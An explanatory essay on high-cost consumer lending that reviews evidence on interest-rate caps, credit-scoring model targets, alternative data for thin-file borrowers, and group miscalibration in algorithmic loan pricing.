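Evidence from American lenders on how borrowers respond to lower rates is suggestive but not conclusive. OppFi's referral figures suggest a weak response, because many applicants who matched with a cheaper lender seem not to have taken its loan. Some may have preferred a quick loan, and the cheaper lender may have eventually turned others down. Better-placed borrowers seem choosier. Oportun's managers told investors that they could get more qualified applicants to take loans by offering terms that suited them better, which implies that a fair number now decline. A lender could measure the response properly by offering randomly chosen applicants a slightly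 lower rate and counting how many accept.

Another check is whether a lender lowers its prices when its costs fall. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Oportun's interest bill fell by about $2.30 per $100 of loans and its charge-offs by $1.20, yet its yield rose by $1.36. In a fiercely competitive market, borrowers would have received some of that saving. The rise is consistent with pricing power, though there are other possible explanations. Oportun was recovering from a stretch of weak profits, and it attributes part of the lower interest bill to a change in accounting. An outsider can repeat the comparison every year.

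Competition also differs among groups of borrowers. *Credit for me but not for thee* (Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller, 2023) counts unsecured instalment loans in Illinois in the six months before the state capped rates. Finance companies, which lend without a bank licence, made 59 percent of the loans to prime borrowers and 90 percent of those to subprime borrowers. Subprime borrowers could rarely turn to a bank or credit union instead. Finance companies could still compete with one another, so these shares don't show whether they overcharged.

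### What rate caps did to lending

A rate cap can help show whether a lender charges high rates because its costs are high or because borrowers have nowhere else to go. If the rate is well above the lender's costs, a moderate cap lowers the price and the lender still wants to lend. If the cap is below the cost of a loan, the lender stops making it.

Several American states cap interest rates at 36 percent a year, or 3 percent a month. The figure comes from a model law of the early twentieth century, not from an estimate of present costs. At that rate, a one-month loan of any size in the worked example loses money if more than 1.9 percent of borrowers default. Even with no defaults, the loan must be at least $100 to break even. Longer loans cover their costs more easily because they earn more interest while the handling cost stays much the same. Chen and Elliehausen (2020), cited by Bolen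 and colleagues, estimate that an instalment loan at 36 percent breaks even at about $2,900.

Illinois imposed its 36 percent cap, with all fees included, in March 2021. Banks and credit unions were exempt. Bolen and colleagues compared lending there with lending in neighbouring Missouri, which had no cap, over the two quarters before the change and the two after it, separately for borrowers with different credit scores. They estimate that the cap cut the number of loans to subprime borrowers by 38 percent and raised the average size of those loans by 35 percent. Together these changes imply that subprime borrowers were lent about 16 percent less money. Among finance companies, the average subprime loan went from $1,940 to $2,938, almost exactly the break-even size. Prime borrowers got 16 percent more loans.

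After Illinois capped loan rates, banks and credit unions made 571 more subprime loans than before, while finance companies made 20,797 fewer. Advocates of caps often expect banks and credit unions to fill that gap, but they replaced only a small share of the lost loans. The study covers only the first six months after the cap and uses a single comparison state. A trade association of lenders collected the credit data, though the researchers say they had full control of the work.

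*Less for You, More for Me* (Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has similar findings. It followed nearly four million households through credit bureau records and compared Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota, which introduced 36 percent caps between 2016 and 2022, with seven states that had none. Within each state, it also compared the 10 percent of borrowers with the lowest credit scores to everyone else, so that a boom or slump in one state would not distort the result.

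In the main estimate, the debts of the riskiest tenth of borrowers fell by 14.7 percent. Borrowers in the next four tenths, with somewhat better scores, got more credit. Total debt in the three states fell by only 0.9 percent, so the caps mostly changed who got loans.

The size of the fall is harder to believe than its direction. *The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (2026), on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, estimates the fall at around $2,000 per borrower after five quarters. Illinois has roughly ten million adults, so a fall of $2,000 for each of the riskiest tenth would total about $2 billion. Yet according to Adams and colleagues, lenders reported only about $1 billion of high-cost loans to the state in all of 2019. That count leaves out some larger loans, but lost high-cost loans probably explain only part of the fall.

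Studies from other countries broadly agree. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite Cuesta and Sepúlveda's 2021 study of Chile's cap as finding less credit for risky borrowers. According to a second post by Liberty Street Economics (2026), banks in Peru responded to a cap on small-business lending by making fewer small loans and more medium-sized ones, which favoured existing customers over new ones. Chakrabarti and colleagues add that the banks shifted money from riskier firms to safer ones only where few banks competed.

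So a 36 percent cap is too low to cover the cost of many small loans to risky borrowers. The old prices may still have been well above cost. The average payday loan in Illinois had an APR of 297 percent in 2020, and a lender that leaves the market under a 36 percent cap might have stayed under a 150 percent cap. These studies compare a 36 percent cap with no cap or a much higher one, so they don't test the wide range in between.

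### Money saved and loans lost

Supporters of the Illinois cap start with borrowers' savings. Adams and colleagues, writing for the Woodstock Institute, a Chicago advocacy group, estimate that the cap saves consumers $663.9 million a year. (Adams helped draft the law.) The figure is the average that borrowers paid each year in interest and fees on high-cost loans from 2015 to 2019, so it assumes that without the cap they would have kept borrowing as before, and that their alternatives cost them nothing. One unusually high year, 2018, adds nearly $50 million to the average. The true saving could be large but well below this estimate.

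The group also reports that lending recorded in the state's database rose from $1.0 billion in 2019 to more than $1.4 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. It acknowledges that the totals are not comparable, because the state removed some kinds of loan from the database and added others, including loans to buy cars.

Opponents start with the borrowers who lost a lender. In the Illinois survey that OppFi cites, most of these borrowers said that the loan had helped, that they had few other options and that they would like to go back. The responses came from the Online Lenders Alliance, a trade body. The survey has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the late bills and utility shutoffs would have happened anyway.

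The Woodstock Institute's own poll is compatible with that result, even though 95 percent of people who had used high-cost loans wanted a cap of 36 percent or lower. People can want cheap loans and also miss the expensive one they used to have, and the poll didn't include a choice between an expensive loan and no loan.

Missed payments should help decide between the two sides. If high-cost loans were harming borrowers, fewer people should have fallen behind on their debts once the loans went away, and more should have if the loans were helping. Chakrabarti and colleagues found no clear change in either direction among the riskiest borrowers. They take this as evidence against the caps, but it counts about as much against the claim that losing these loans did serious harm. Missed payments are also a crude measure of harm, because 57 percent of the group already had at least one overdue account,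 and credit files don't show hardships such as a skipped meal or a disconnected phone.

Some borrowers could also still get expensive loans. The Illinois woman who received OppFi's email took out her loan in November 2023, well after the cap, through a bank in Utah, which has no limit on rates. Adams and colleagues argue that such loans break Illinois law, while OppFi describes itself as only a technology platform. These loans make both the savings and the loss of access smaller than they would be if lenders couldn't get around the cap.

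Whether a price cap helps borrowers overall depends on how many people lose access to loans and how much worse off that leaves them. Suppose 100 people each pay a payday lender $361 for a $500 loan. A cap brings the price down to Oportun's $96, but 38 of them can no longer borrow. The other 62 save $265 each, or $16,430 in all. The cap does more good than harm unless losing the loan leaves each of the 38 worse off by more than $432, after counting the $361 they no longer pay. The loss could easily be that large for someone who loses a car and then a job. Someone who would only have rolled the debt over for months may be better off without the loan. If 60 people lost access instead of 38, the threshold would drop to $177.

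A cap could also follow costs more closely. If the law let lenders charge a small fixed amount per loan plus a percentage, they could cover the cost of handling a $50 loan without being allowed to charge a triple-digit rate on a $3,000 loan.

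## What the scoring model is told to maximise

In the worked example of the $50 loan, halving defaults lowered the break-even fee more than any other change, which is why lenders put so much effort into predicting who will repay. A scoring model predicts whatever outcome its builders choose. Most lenders have it predict default, but some have it predict profit, which can rank the same applicants differently.

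### From past loans to a decision

A lender builds a credit model from loans it has already made. For each loan, it needs what it knew about the applicant at the time (the inputs) and the outcome it wants to predict (the target). Software finds patterns that link the two and uses them to score new applicants. The lender sets a cut-off score and refuses everyone on the wrong side of it.

Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, built such a model for RappiCard, a Mexican credit card company part-owned by the delivery app Rappi. The model covers applicants with too little credit history to have a bureau score.

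1. **Past loans.** The researchers had a sample of 686,277 people who applied between November 2020 and November 2022. RappiCard had approved 136,062 of them, using simple rules. The researchers kept the 123,042 who had used the card and held it for at least 120 days afterwards.
2. **Inputs.** These included the applicant's type of phone and email provider, every item ordered through the app, and statistics about the neighbourhood.
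3. **Target.** A borrower counted as a defaulter once a payment was more than 60 days overdue.
4. **Training.** The software built a long series of small decision trees from 80 percent of the cards, each tree correcting errors left by the ones before. The researchers held back the other 20 percent for testing.
5. **Cut-off.** They assumed that RappiCard would approve anyone with a predicted default risk of 20 percent or less, in line with its own target.

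The model had an AUC of 0.752 on the test cards. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the usual measure of how well a score ranks people. Given one defaulter and one reliable borrower picked at random, this model rates the defaulter as riskier about 75 percent of the time. A coin toss would give an AUC of 0.5. Some lenders report the Gini coefficient instead, which is twice the AUC minus one, or about 0.50 here.

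The most profitable cut-off depends on the price. The $50 loan costs the lender $52.50, including funds and handling. At a fee of 15 percent, a borrower who repays pays $57.50, so the lender at least breaks even only if the chance of repayment is 91.3 percent or higher (52.50 ÷ 57.50), and it should refuse anyone with a default risk above 8.7 percent. At a fee of 30 percent, the cut-off rises to 19.2 percent. A lender can therefore approve riskier borrowers by charging everyone more, at least until the higher fee drives careful borrowers away.

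Applicants close to the cut-off are called marginal applicants. The lender earns almost nothing on them and makes its money on safer applicants, so the default rate of the whole portfolio is well below the cut-off. With RappiCard's cut-off of 20 percent, about 10 percent of approved borrowers would default.

### Three targets, two applicants

Suppose a lender offers one-month loans of $100 for a $10 fee. It refunds half the fee to anyone who repays within two weeks and charges $8 for late payment. Each loan costs the lender $2 in funding and handling.

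Grace has a 2 percent chance of defaulting. If she repays, she will do so early and never borrow again. Peter has a 14 percent chance of defaulting on his first loan. If he repays, he will do so late and take up to five more loans, paying late each time, with a 5 percent chance of default on each. The lender stops lending to him if he defaults.

| Target | Grace | Peter | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
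| Chance of default on this loan | 2% | 14% | Grace |
| Expected profit on this loan | $0.90 | −$0.52 | Grace |
| Expected profit over all loans | $0.90 | $38.78 | Peter |

Grace has a 98 percent chance of paying back $105, and lending to her costs $102. Peter has an 86 percent chance of paying back $118, so the lender expects to lose a little on his first loan. Each later loan to him earns the lender $10.10, and he takes about 3.9 of those on average.

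A lender that minimises default would probably refuse Peter, while one that maximises lifetime profit would want him far more than Grace. He is valuable to the second lender mainly because he struggles to pay on time. If it dropped its late fee, his lifetime profit would fall from $38.78 to $2.33. The lifetime target seems to widen access because Peter looks more like an underserved borrower than Grace does, but none of the three targets includes what the loans do for him, although a lender could add that.

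The targets also differ in how long they take to observe. A lender knows within months whether someone has defaulted on a first loan, but may need a year or two to see lifetime profit, and by then its prices and customers may have changed. Lifetime profit also depends on what the lender does. If the lender raises Peter's limit or sends him reminders, its old records no longer predict his lifetime profit well.

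Researchers without suitable repayment data sometimes predict something else instead. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) tested a method on survey data from four East African countries by predicting who had a bank account. The researchers wanted to see how well the method's decisions could be explained for different groups, and no public African repayment data had the details they needed. That choice was reasonable for their purpose, but a lender that approved people on such a score would favour those who already had bank accounts.

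### Does it pay to predict profit?

In Mexico, RappiCard would apparently gain little by using a scoring model that predicts profit instead of default. In 2025 slides covering about 155,000 RappiCard accounts, Chioda and colleagues trained one model to predict default within twelve months and another to predict whether a card would make a profit. The default model had an AUC of 0.796 and the profit model 0.598, but because the models predict different outcomes, it is fairer to compare how much money the lender would have made with each. In the slides, the default model earned more. In the version due to appear in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026) report that the two earn similar amounts.

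The accounts help explain why. In an average month, a card brought in 63 pesos of interest and 12 of late fees, while write-offs cost 53 and funding 28. Shops paid 37 pesos in card fees, but RappiCard passed 36 of them on to customers as rewards. After other items, the average card lost about 13 pesos a month. Defaults caused most of the big losses, and a default model is already designed to predict those. Heavy spenders earned the company almost nothing because of the rewards. The remaining way to make money was to find people who carry a large debt, pay the interest and don't default, but the software could not reliably identify them in advance.

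A high-cost lender in the United Kingdom had the opposite experience. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) studied its records from a time when staff made the lending decisions. The lender's long-run profit depended mostly on how many loans each customer took, but it judged staff by defaults on first loans because waiting one or two years to assess an employee seemed impractical.

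Within each branch, the lender assigned first-time applicants by rotation to staff of the same nationality. Some staff were more lenient than others, so whether a marginal applicant got a loan depended partly on luck. By comparing applicants who drew lenient and strict staff, the researchers could estimate how much profit the marginal ones brought. If staff had applied the same standard to everyone, marginal applicants from every group would have been about equally profitable. In fact:

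- Marginal immigrant applicants brought in £566 more than marginal native-born ones, nearly four times as much.
- Marginal older applicants brought in £348 more than younger ones, over twice as much.
- Marginal men and women brought in about the same.

Staff had therefore been turning away immigrants and older people who would have been profitable customers. Prejudice is an unlikely explanation, because the gaps disappeared when the researchers looked at first-loan defaults instead of long-run profit, and because staff usually shared the applicants' nationality. Staff were responding to the lender's incentives, which rewarded them for avoiding first-loan defaults. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that the lender would have earned 58 percent more per applicant on marginal decisions, and over 30 percent more across all applicants, by using a machine-learning rule aimed at long-run profit.

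The Mexican and British results are compatible. RappiCard's losses came from default, so predicting default captured most of what mattered for profit. The British lender made its money from repeat borrowing, which a score for default on the first loan doesn't measure. The British study also compared a model with people, whereas the Mexican study compared two models.

The British case is awkward for a lender with a dual mandate. A scoring model aimed at profit would have approved people whom staff wrongly refused, because those people were likely to take many expensive loans. The profit figures don't measure whether the borrowers were glad of those loans.

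### Learning only from people who got a loan

RappiCard refused 550,215 of the 686,277 applicants in the first sample. Nobody knows whether they would have repaid, so the researchers could train and test their model only on the roughly 20% of applicants whom RappiCard had approved.

A lender's past approvals can mislead a model. Suppose a lender has always refused people without a steady job, except for a few whom a loan officer knew to be reliable, and those few repaid. A model trained on these records would rate people without steady jobs as good risks, and would do badly if the lender began approving all of them. The losses would show up in the lender's accounts within months. The opposite mistake lasts longer. If a model wrongly rates a group as risky and the lender refuses them all, the lender never collects the repayment data that would correct the rating.

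*Invisible Primes* (2022), a study of the American online lending platform Upstart by Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, found that among Upstart's borrowers with credit scores between about 600 and 660, a higher score did not go with fewer defaults. The researchers see this as evidence that credit scores are of little use in judging such people. But Upstart approves people with low scores when something else about them looks good, and that alone could make the score look useless among its borrowers. Among applicants Upstart had turned down, a lower score did go with more missed credit card payments.

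A lender can learn more by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. If it makes the same $50 loan, at a 15 percent fee, to 1,000 applicants with a predicted default risk of 20 percent, it spends $52.50 per loan and collects an average of $46.00, so the trial costs $6,500. If 200 of these borrowers buy airtime on a regular schedule and only 12 of them (6 percent) default, lending to similar people in future would earn $1.55 per loan. About 4,200 such loans would cover the cost of the trial.

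The lender should still be cautious about that result. Twelve defaults among 200 people are compatible with a true default rate of about 3 to 10 percent, and the lender breaks even at 8.7 percent. If it tested dozens of traits before settling on airtime, airtime may have predicted repayment only by chance. A bigger trial would settle the question but cost more. Lending $10 instead of $50 would cut its cost to about $2,900, but people may repay a $10 loan just to qualify for a larger one.

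Few lenders approve every applicant, but an Asian microloan website did so for a trial period. *Assessing loan applicants' credit risk via smartphone activities helps improve financial inclusion*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes the study by Lu, Zhang and Li (2023). Because the website made more than 5,200 loans without selecting applicants, the researchers could test different scoring models on people whom a normal process would have refused. Models using conventional data favoured applicants with higher incomes and more education. Adding smartphone activity improved the researchers' measure of inclusion by 23 percent and profitability by 42 percent, and social media data did somewhat less well on both. The website charged everyone the same rate, so the profit figures may not apply to lenders that price by risk.

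### Why scores are noisier for thin files

A conventional credit score draws on hundreds of events for someone with thirty years of repayments, but for a thin-file borrower it may draw on only a phone contract and a store card. A single forgotten bill can then change the score a lot. According to Di Maggio and colleagues, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that credit scores are noisier indicators of default risk for Americans with thin files, and estimated what the mortgage market would gain from fixing this.

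A noisy score can be right on average for a group and still do harm. Suppose a lender's cut-off is a 10 percent chance of default, and it has 100 thin-file applicants, 50 with a 4 percent chance and 50 with a 20 percent chance.

| How often the data put an applicant in the right half | Predicted risk of those who look safe | Safe applicants approved | Risky applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|
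| Always | 4.0% | 50 | 0 |
| 70% of the time | 8.8% | 35 | 15 |
| 60% of the time | 10.4% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the lender refuses everyone, including 50 people who would have been good customers. The applicants who look safe include too many who aren't, so their predicted risk is just above the cut-off. This happens without any arithmetical mistake or prejudice on the lender's part. In a group with an average risk below the cut-off, noise would have the opposite effect, and more of the risky applicants would be approved.

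Better information is the natural remedy, which is the best argument for alternative data. But alternative data can also be sparse. Chioda and colleagues found that their model's AUC was 0.777 for applicants with at least 27 orders on the delivery app and 0.707 for those with two or fewer.

### New borrowers or other lenders' customers?

A better model can help a lender find good borrowers whom everyone else refuses, or pick out its rivals' safest customers. The AUC might be the same in both cases, so studies of accuracy alone can't show whether alternative data widen access.

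Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German furniture website that ships goods first and gives customers 14 days to pay. They predicted default from ten facts that any website can see, such as device type, time of day and whether the customer's name appears in the email address. Customers with their name in the address were 30 percent less likely to default. The ten facts alone predicted default with an AUC of 0.696, against 0.683 for a credit bureau score and 0.736 for the two together. The ten facts worked about equally well for customers without a bureau score.

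That is an impressive result for data that cost nothing to collect. In a later draft, Berg and colleagues report that defaults fell after the company began using the data, but the share of customers who got credit stayed roughly the same. Some people with low bureau scores gained access to credit, while others with middling scores but a poor digital footprint lost it. About 94 percent of the purchases in the study came from people who already had a bureau score. The company refused credit to anyone with a predicted default risk above 10 percent, a cutoff it based on its profit margin, and the new data did not change that margin.

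Phone records are a more obvious tool for scoring people outside the banking system, because they contain clues about spending, travel and social contacts. Björkegren and Grissen (2020) used them to predict repayment in a South American country. According to Chioda and colleagues' summary, phone data gave an AUC of 0.719 for the 15 percent of people with no credit history, while phone and bureau data together gave 0.708 for the other 85 percent. So a lender could rank people without a credit history about as well as people with one. The figures don't show how many people without a credit history the lender would approve.

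The strongest evidence of wider approval comes from Upstart, whose model uses education and job history as well as credit records. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio and colleagues, one of whom worked at Upstart, had data on 770,523 of its loans and compared its decisions with those of a more traditional model that Upstart had developed with the CFPB. According to the accepted version, Upstart approves 15 to 30 percent of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject, and offers them lower rates. In the 2022 draft, about two-thirds of the gain in accuracy came from the extra data and the rest from a more sophisticated algorithm. Loans to people with low scores did not earn less than other loans, which supports the claim that lending can be both inclusive and profitable.

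These borrowers already had access to credit, though. Everyone in the sample had a credit score, the average borrower had 18 accounts on file, and most borrowed to pay off credit cards. Upstart seems to have given better terms to existing credit users whom banks had underrated, which is useful but different from reaching the unbanked. According to the study, the applicants who would lose out if all lenders adopted such a model tend to be older, with long credit histories, and are less likely to have been to college.

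Other evidence suggests that fintech lenders compete for good customers. *Fintech Borrowers* (2019), a study of American personal loans, found that fintech borrowers were younger than other borrowers, had higher incomes and better credit histories, and lived in richer neighbourhoods. Upstart's typical customer, with a credit score of about 653, does not fit that description, so lenders probably differ a good deal in whom they lend to.

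RappiCard comes closest to reaching new borrowers, since no one in the sample had ever had a credit card. But the borrowers were 25 years old on average and ordered restaurant meals through a smartphone, so many might soon have got a card from another lender. RappiCard had also approved all of them under its old rules. At the 20 percent cut-off, the new model would have refused about 45 percent of the borrowers in the test data. There are no repayment data for the applicants whom the old rules had turned away. Unless the new model approved many of them, RappiCard would have ended up with fewer defaults and fewer customers.

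### How teams in Nairobi decide what counts as risk

Academic studies usually start with a tidy set of past loans, which new lenders often don't have. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports on nine months of fieldwork in 2025 with four credit-scoring startups in Nairobi, plus interviews with people at banks, phone companies and regulators. A consultant who had built scores for several African markets told the researchers that a first model begins with points that experienced staff assign to customer traits, and called this "guesswork".

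One startup, which the researchers call Moonshot, guessed that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would repay. It tested this with loans of about $4. Only about 20 percent of borrowers repaid, so the test cost Moonshot roughly $3 per borrower. Moonshot's explanation was that people with high cash flow didn't care about small penalties. Many were also borrowing from five or six lenders and choosing whom to pay first.

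Moonshot then began adjusting loan limits to risk instead of only approving or rejecting applicants. If two applicants could each afford to repay 20,000 shillings but one looked less likely to do so, it gave that person a lower limit and raised it later if they repaid. This lets a doubtful applicant keep borrowing and produces repayment data about them. It also gives borrowers a reason to look more active than they are, which the teams spent much of their effort guarding against.

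Some of those precautions fall hardest on poorer people. Moonshot checks whether several people have applied for loans from one phone, which can be a sign of fraud. But Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that people in rural areas and low-income people in cities commonly share phones. Phone numbers cause a similar problem because companies resell them after a period of disuse, and a new owner can inherit a stranger's bad debts.

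Banks in the study complained that good test results didn't prevent bad loans. One product manager described models with a Gini of 0.80 or more and default rates of 15 to 30 percent. The Gini measures only whether riskier people rank below safer ones, so it doesn't imply a particular default rate, although Mwesigwa and colleagues suggest that such a Gini should go with defaults of 3 to 6 percent. A model can rank applicants very well but be badly calibrated, predicting 5 percent defaults where 25 percent occur. A lender that sets its cut-off by those predictions will approve far too many people.

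The same manager said that 20 to 30 percent of new mass-market borrowers default, and that repeat customers cover the losses. He thought a good score might bring defaults down to 10 or 15 percent, but no lower. He asked how much a lender should spend to find each good customer.

The Kenyan government took a different approach with the Hustler Fund, a digital loan scheme launched in November 2022. According to a phone company engineer interviewed by the researchers, existing scores excluded most of the population, so the fund's designers left out two of the usual signals, gambling and the amount of money moving through an account. The fund reached 26 million borrowers. The same engineer put its repayment rate well below 40 percent, compared with around 60 percent for mobile loans generally.

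The government had also announced that it would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus, which removed one of the main reasons to repay, so the missing signals may not be the only cause of the defaults. The engineer added that the companies involved had seen the fund as a political promise from the start. On a live broadcast, the official in charge emphasised the 5 million borrowers who, she said, were repaying well.

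## Who gains and loses access when lenders target profit

The designers of Kenya's Hustler Fund gave up some predictive power to reach more people. Most lenders instead use prediction to find the applicants who will earn them the most, so people who would earn them less may lose access to credit.

A lender's records show repayment only for the applicants it approved. *Profits and Social Impacts* (Athey, Fava and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by reusing data from three experiments in which lenders had approved some applicants at random.

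### Three lenders that left approvals to chance

All three experiments date from the 2000s, and everyone in the data was a marginal applicant. In South Africa, a for-profit lender offered high-interest consumer loans. In the Philippines, another lent to people with very small businesses. In Bosnia, the loans went to poorer people whom lenders usually consider too risky.

The original Philippine study, *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation*, describes a lender that made three-month loans at about 60 percent a year on the outskirts of Manila. A scoring model separated the clearly good and clearly bad applicants from the marginal ones, and the lender approved each marginal applicant with a probability fixed in advance. Chance therefore decided which of the 1,601 people in the trial got a loan.

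Lending by random draw produced repayment records for people whom nobody had handpicked. The people who lost the draw also serve as a comparison group for later changes among borrowers, such as a rise in income.

Altiorem's *Profits and social impacts*, a summary of the study, sets out the method:

1. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the profit on a loan from the borrower's characteristics.
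2. They worked out what each lender would have earned by lending only to the third of applicants with the highest predicted profit.
3. They compared this with a "balanced" policy, under which the lender picks the most profitable third within each fifth of the income distribution.
4. They estimated separately how much a loan changed each person's income.

The table shows how much each policy would have added to the average profit margin on a loan.

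| Gain in profit margin, in percentage points | South Africa | Philippines | All three lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable third of all applicants | 7.4 | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| Most profitable third within each income fifth | 3.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of the gain given up | 51% | 36% | 48% |

Targeting profit would have moved lending away from women, people with less schooling and people with lower incomes. So profit and reach conflicted for these lenders, contrary to what most lenders with a dual mandate tell the public. But under the balanced policy, the lenders in both South Africa and the Philippines could have earned more than they did while lending to about the same mix of incomes.

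In Bosnia, the model could not reliably predict which applicants would be profitable. If the figures for all three lenders are simple averages, the third of Bosnian applicants that the model ranked highest were about 1.6 points less profitable than applicants in general. A lender that relied on the model might have turned away poorer people and women and gained nothing from it. In Mexico, RappiCard's researchers also couldn't identify profitable customers in advance.

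### The same choice with fifteen applicants

Suppose 15 people, three from each fifth of the income distribution, each ask for $100, and the lender has a good estimate of the profit on each loan.

| Income group | Best applicant | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $0 | −$5 | −$7 |
| Second fifth | $2 | −$3 | −$6 |
| Middle fifth | $5 | −$1 | −$4 |
| Fourth fifth | $11 | $8 | −$1 |
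| Richest fifth | $12 | $10 | $9 |

- If the lender approves everyone, it earns $30 on $1,500, a margin of 2 percent.
- If it approves the most profitable five, it earns $50 on $500, or 10 percent. All five come from the two richest groups.
- If it approves the best applicant in each group, it earns $30 on $500, or 6 percent.

The balanced policy gives up half of the 8-point gain, much as in the South African data. It costs $20 in profit and moves three loans to people in the lower three groups. Swapping the $8 applicant for the $5 one costs $3, the next swap, from $9 to $2, costs $7, and the last, from $10 to $0, costs $10. A lender willing to give up some profit to benefit borrowers could stop after any of these. If it values a dollar of benefit to borrowers as much as a dollar of profit, it should make the last swap only if the loan does at least $10 more good for the poorer applicant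 than for the richer one.

The example also shows that a lender can earn more profit at a lower margin. A lender with enough money would approve all seven people whose loans add to its profit, including one from the second fifth and one from the middle. It would earn $57, and its margin would fall to about 8 percent. A lender that aims for a high margin can therefore exclude people whom a lender aiming for total profit would accept. If a lender has only $500 to lend, though, lending to the top five earns the most.

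### How far the result carries

The 7- and 9-point gains apply only to marginal applicants. If a lender applied the same model to all its applicants, its overall mix of borrowers would probably change less, since the safest ones would stay. But marginal applicants are usually the people a lender means when it claims to widen access, so they are the right group for testing that claim.

The result is harder to apply to a phone lender today, because the loans were old and none of the lenders was a fintech company. Phone records or bank transactions might help a lender find profitable customers among the poor, which would make the conflict milder, but they might equally help it identify unprofitable ones that the older data missed. Björkegren and Grissen's phone scores and Upstart's model point to the first possibility, but neither study compared profit targeting across income groups.

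The study's estimates are too imprecise to show whether targeting profit would have raised or lowered borrowers' incomes. Altiorem reports estimated gains of 18 percent in South Africa and 47 percent in the Philippines, with standard errors of 31 and 37 percentage points. The plausible ranges are therefore roughly −43 to +79 percent for South Africa and −26 to +120 percent for the Philippines. A lender that cited the 47 percent estimate as evidence of social benefit would be misusing it.

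Because profit is easier to measure than benefit, a lender's predictions of profit will tend to improve faster than its predictions of benefit. According to Altiorem's summary, the study concludes that this could make it harder for a lender to keep a credible dual mandate unless regulators or investors insist on social targets.

### An audit of 80,000 American loans

Access also depends on price, where a scoring model's errors matter as much as its target. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a large American fintech platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human involvement. They had the repayment records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and every variable the platform used to estimate risk. The platform can't ask applicants their race, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names.

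The audit is based on an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk accurately and treats everyone alike, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has been charging that group too much for its risk.

Loans to women returned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their actual risk, women paid too much, while men and Black borrowers got comparatively good terms.

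Default rates would be a worse test. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10 percent. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2 percent and most in another have 8 percent, the two groups' default rates will differ a lot, even though the lender applied the same rule to both and estimated every risk correctly.

Coots and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gaps in returns, and neither seemed to account for them. The first was that groups with low returns were safer, since the platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans. But its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, and the lender also lost a larger share of the money it lent to these groups. The second was that some groups shop around more and accept only good offers. The gaps remained when the researchers estimated returns as if every approved applicant had taken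 the first offer.

### When a score is wrong about a group

The most likely cause is miscalibration. A model is calibrated for a group if its predicted default rate for that group matches the actual rate. A model can correctly predict the average default rate across all borrowers and still be wrong for each group.

Suppose a model predicts a 10 percent default risk for each of 1,000 women and 1,000 men. If 80 of the women and 120 of the men default, the total of 200 matches the prediction. But in the earlier $50 loan example, the break-even fee is 16.7 percent at a default rate of 10 percent and 14.1 percent at a rate of 8 percent. A lender that charges everyone the 16.7 percent fee therefore overcharges each woman by about $1.27 and undercharges the men. If it refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 9 percent, it turns away all the women, though their actual default rate is 8 percent.

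The platform would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same data, without race or gender. It underestimated how often Black borrowers default and slightly overestimated how often women do. It was well calibrated for men and for the other racial groups. To check the real score, the researchers compared people offered the same APR. At any given APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. This is consistent with the real score making the same errors as the substitute. An outside regulator could run this check without seeing the model.

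When the researchers added race and gender to the substitute model, its predictions matched the actual default rates in every group. They estimate that a lender using it would change its decisions as follows:

| | Approval rate | Average APR |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial groups | +1 point | about the same |
| Women | +1.5 points | about the same |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |

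The correction needs this information because a model without data on gender gives the same prediction to a woman and a man whose files are identical. If women with such files default less often than men, the shared prediction will be wrong for at least one group. A lender could look for another fact that explains the difference, but Coots and colleagues point out that nobody knows what it might be. American law forbids using race or gender in the decision itself.

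The correction barely changed the model's overall accuracy, raising its AUC from 0.665 to 0.667, but it moved Black applicants' approval rate by three percentage points. A lender that tracks only AUC would see no reason to look further.

For a lender with a dual mandate, fixing the error would help women but reduce Black applicants' access somewhat, so a more accurate score isn't automatically more inclusive. A loan priced below its risk doesn't always help the borrower either, since some of the extra borrowers default and damage their credit records.

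The audit also covers only the pricing of loans the platform made. If a lender refused half of all Black applicants at random and priced the rest correctly, returns would be equal and the test would not detect the discrimination. Errors in guessing race from names and addresses probably make the gaps look smaller than they are.

### Women who borrow by phone

Women were more profitable than men at the American platform, but targeting profit would have excluded them in the three experiments. The findings come from different countries and kinds of loan. Both could hold even for one lender, because the audit compares returns per dollar among people who already have loans, while a profit target can also reward larger loans, repeat borrowing or late fees. In the earlier example, Peter, who kept paying late, was worth far more to the lender than Grace, the reliable borrower.

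In *The Gendered Algorithm*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Smith (2025) surveyed 342 users of one lender's smartphone app in Kenya. Women's loans averaged about $117 and men's about $141, a 17 percent gap that was borderline statistically significant. The gap was clearer among smaller loans than among large ones. About 11 percent of women and 15 percent of men said they had defaulted at some point, and 38 percent of women and 46 percent of men said they had paid late, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

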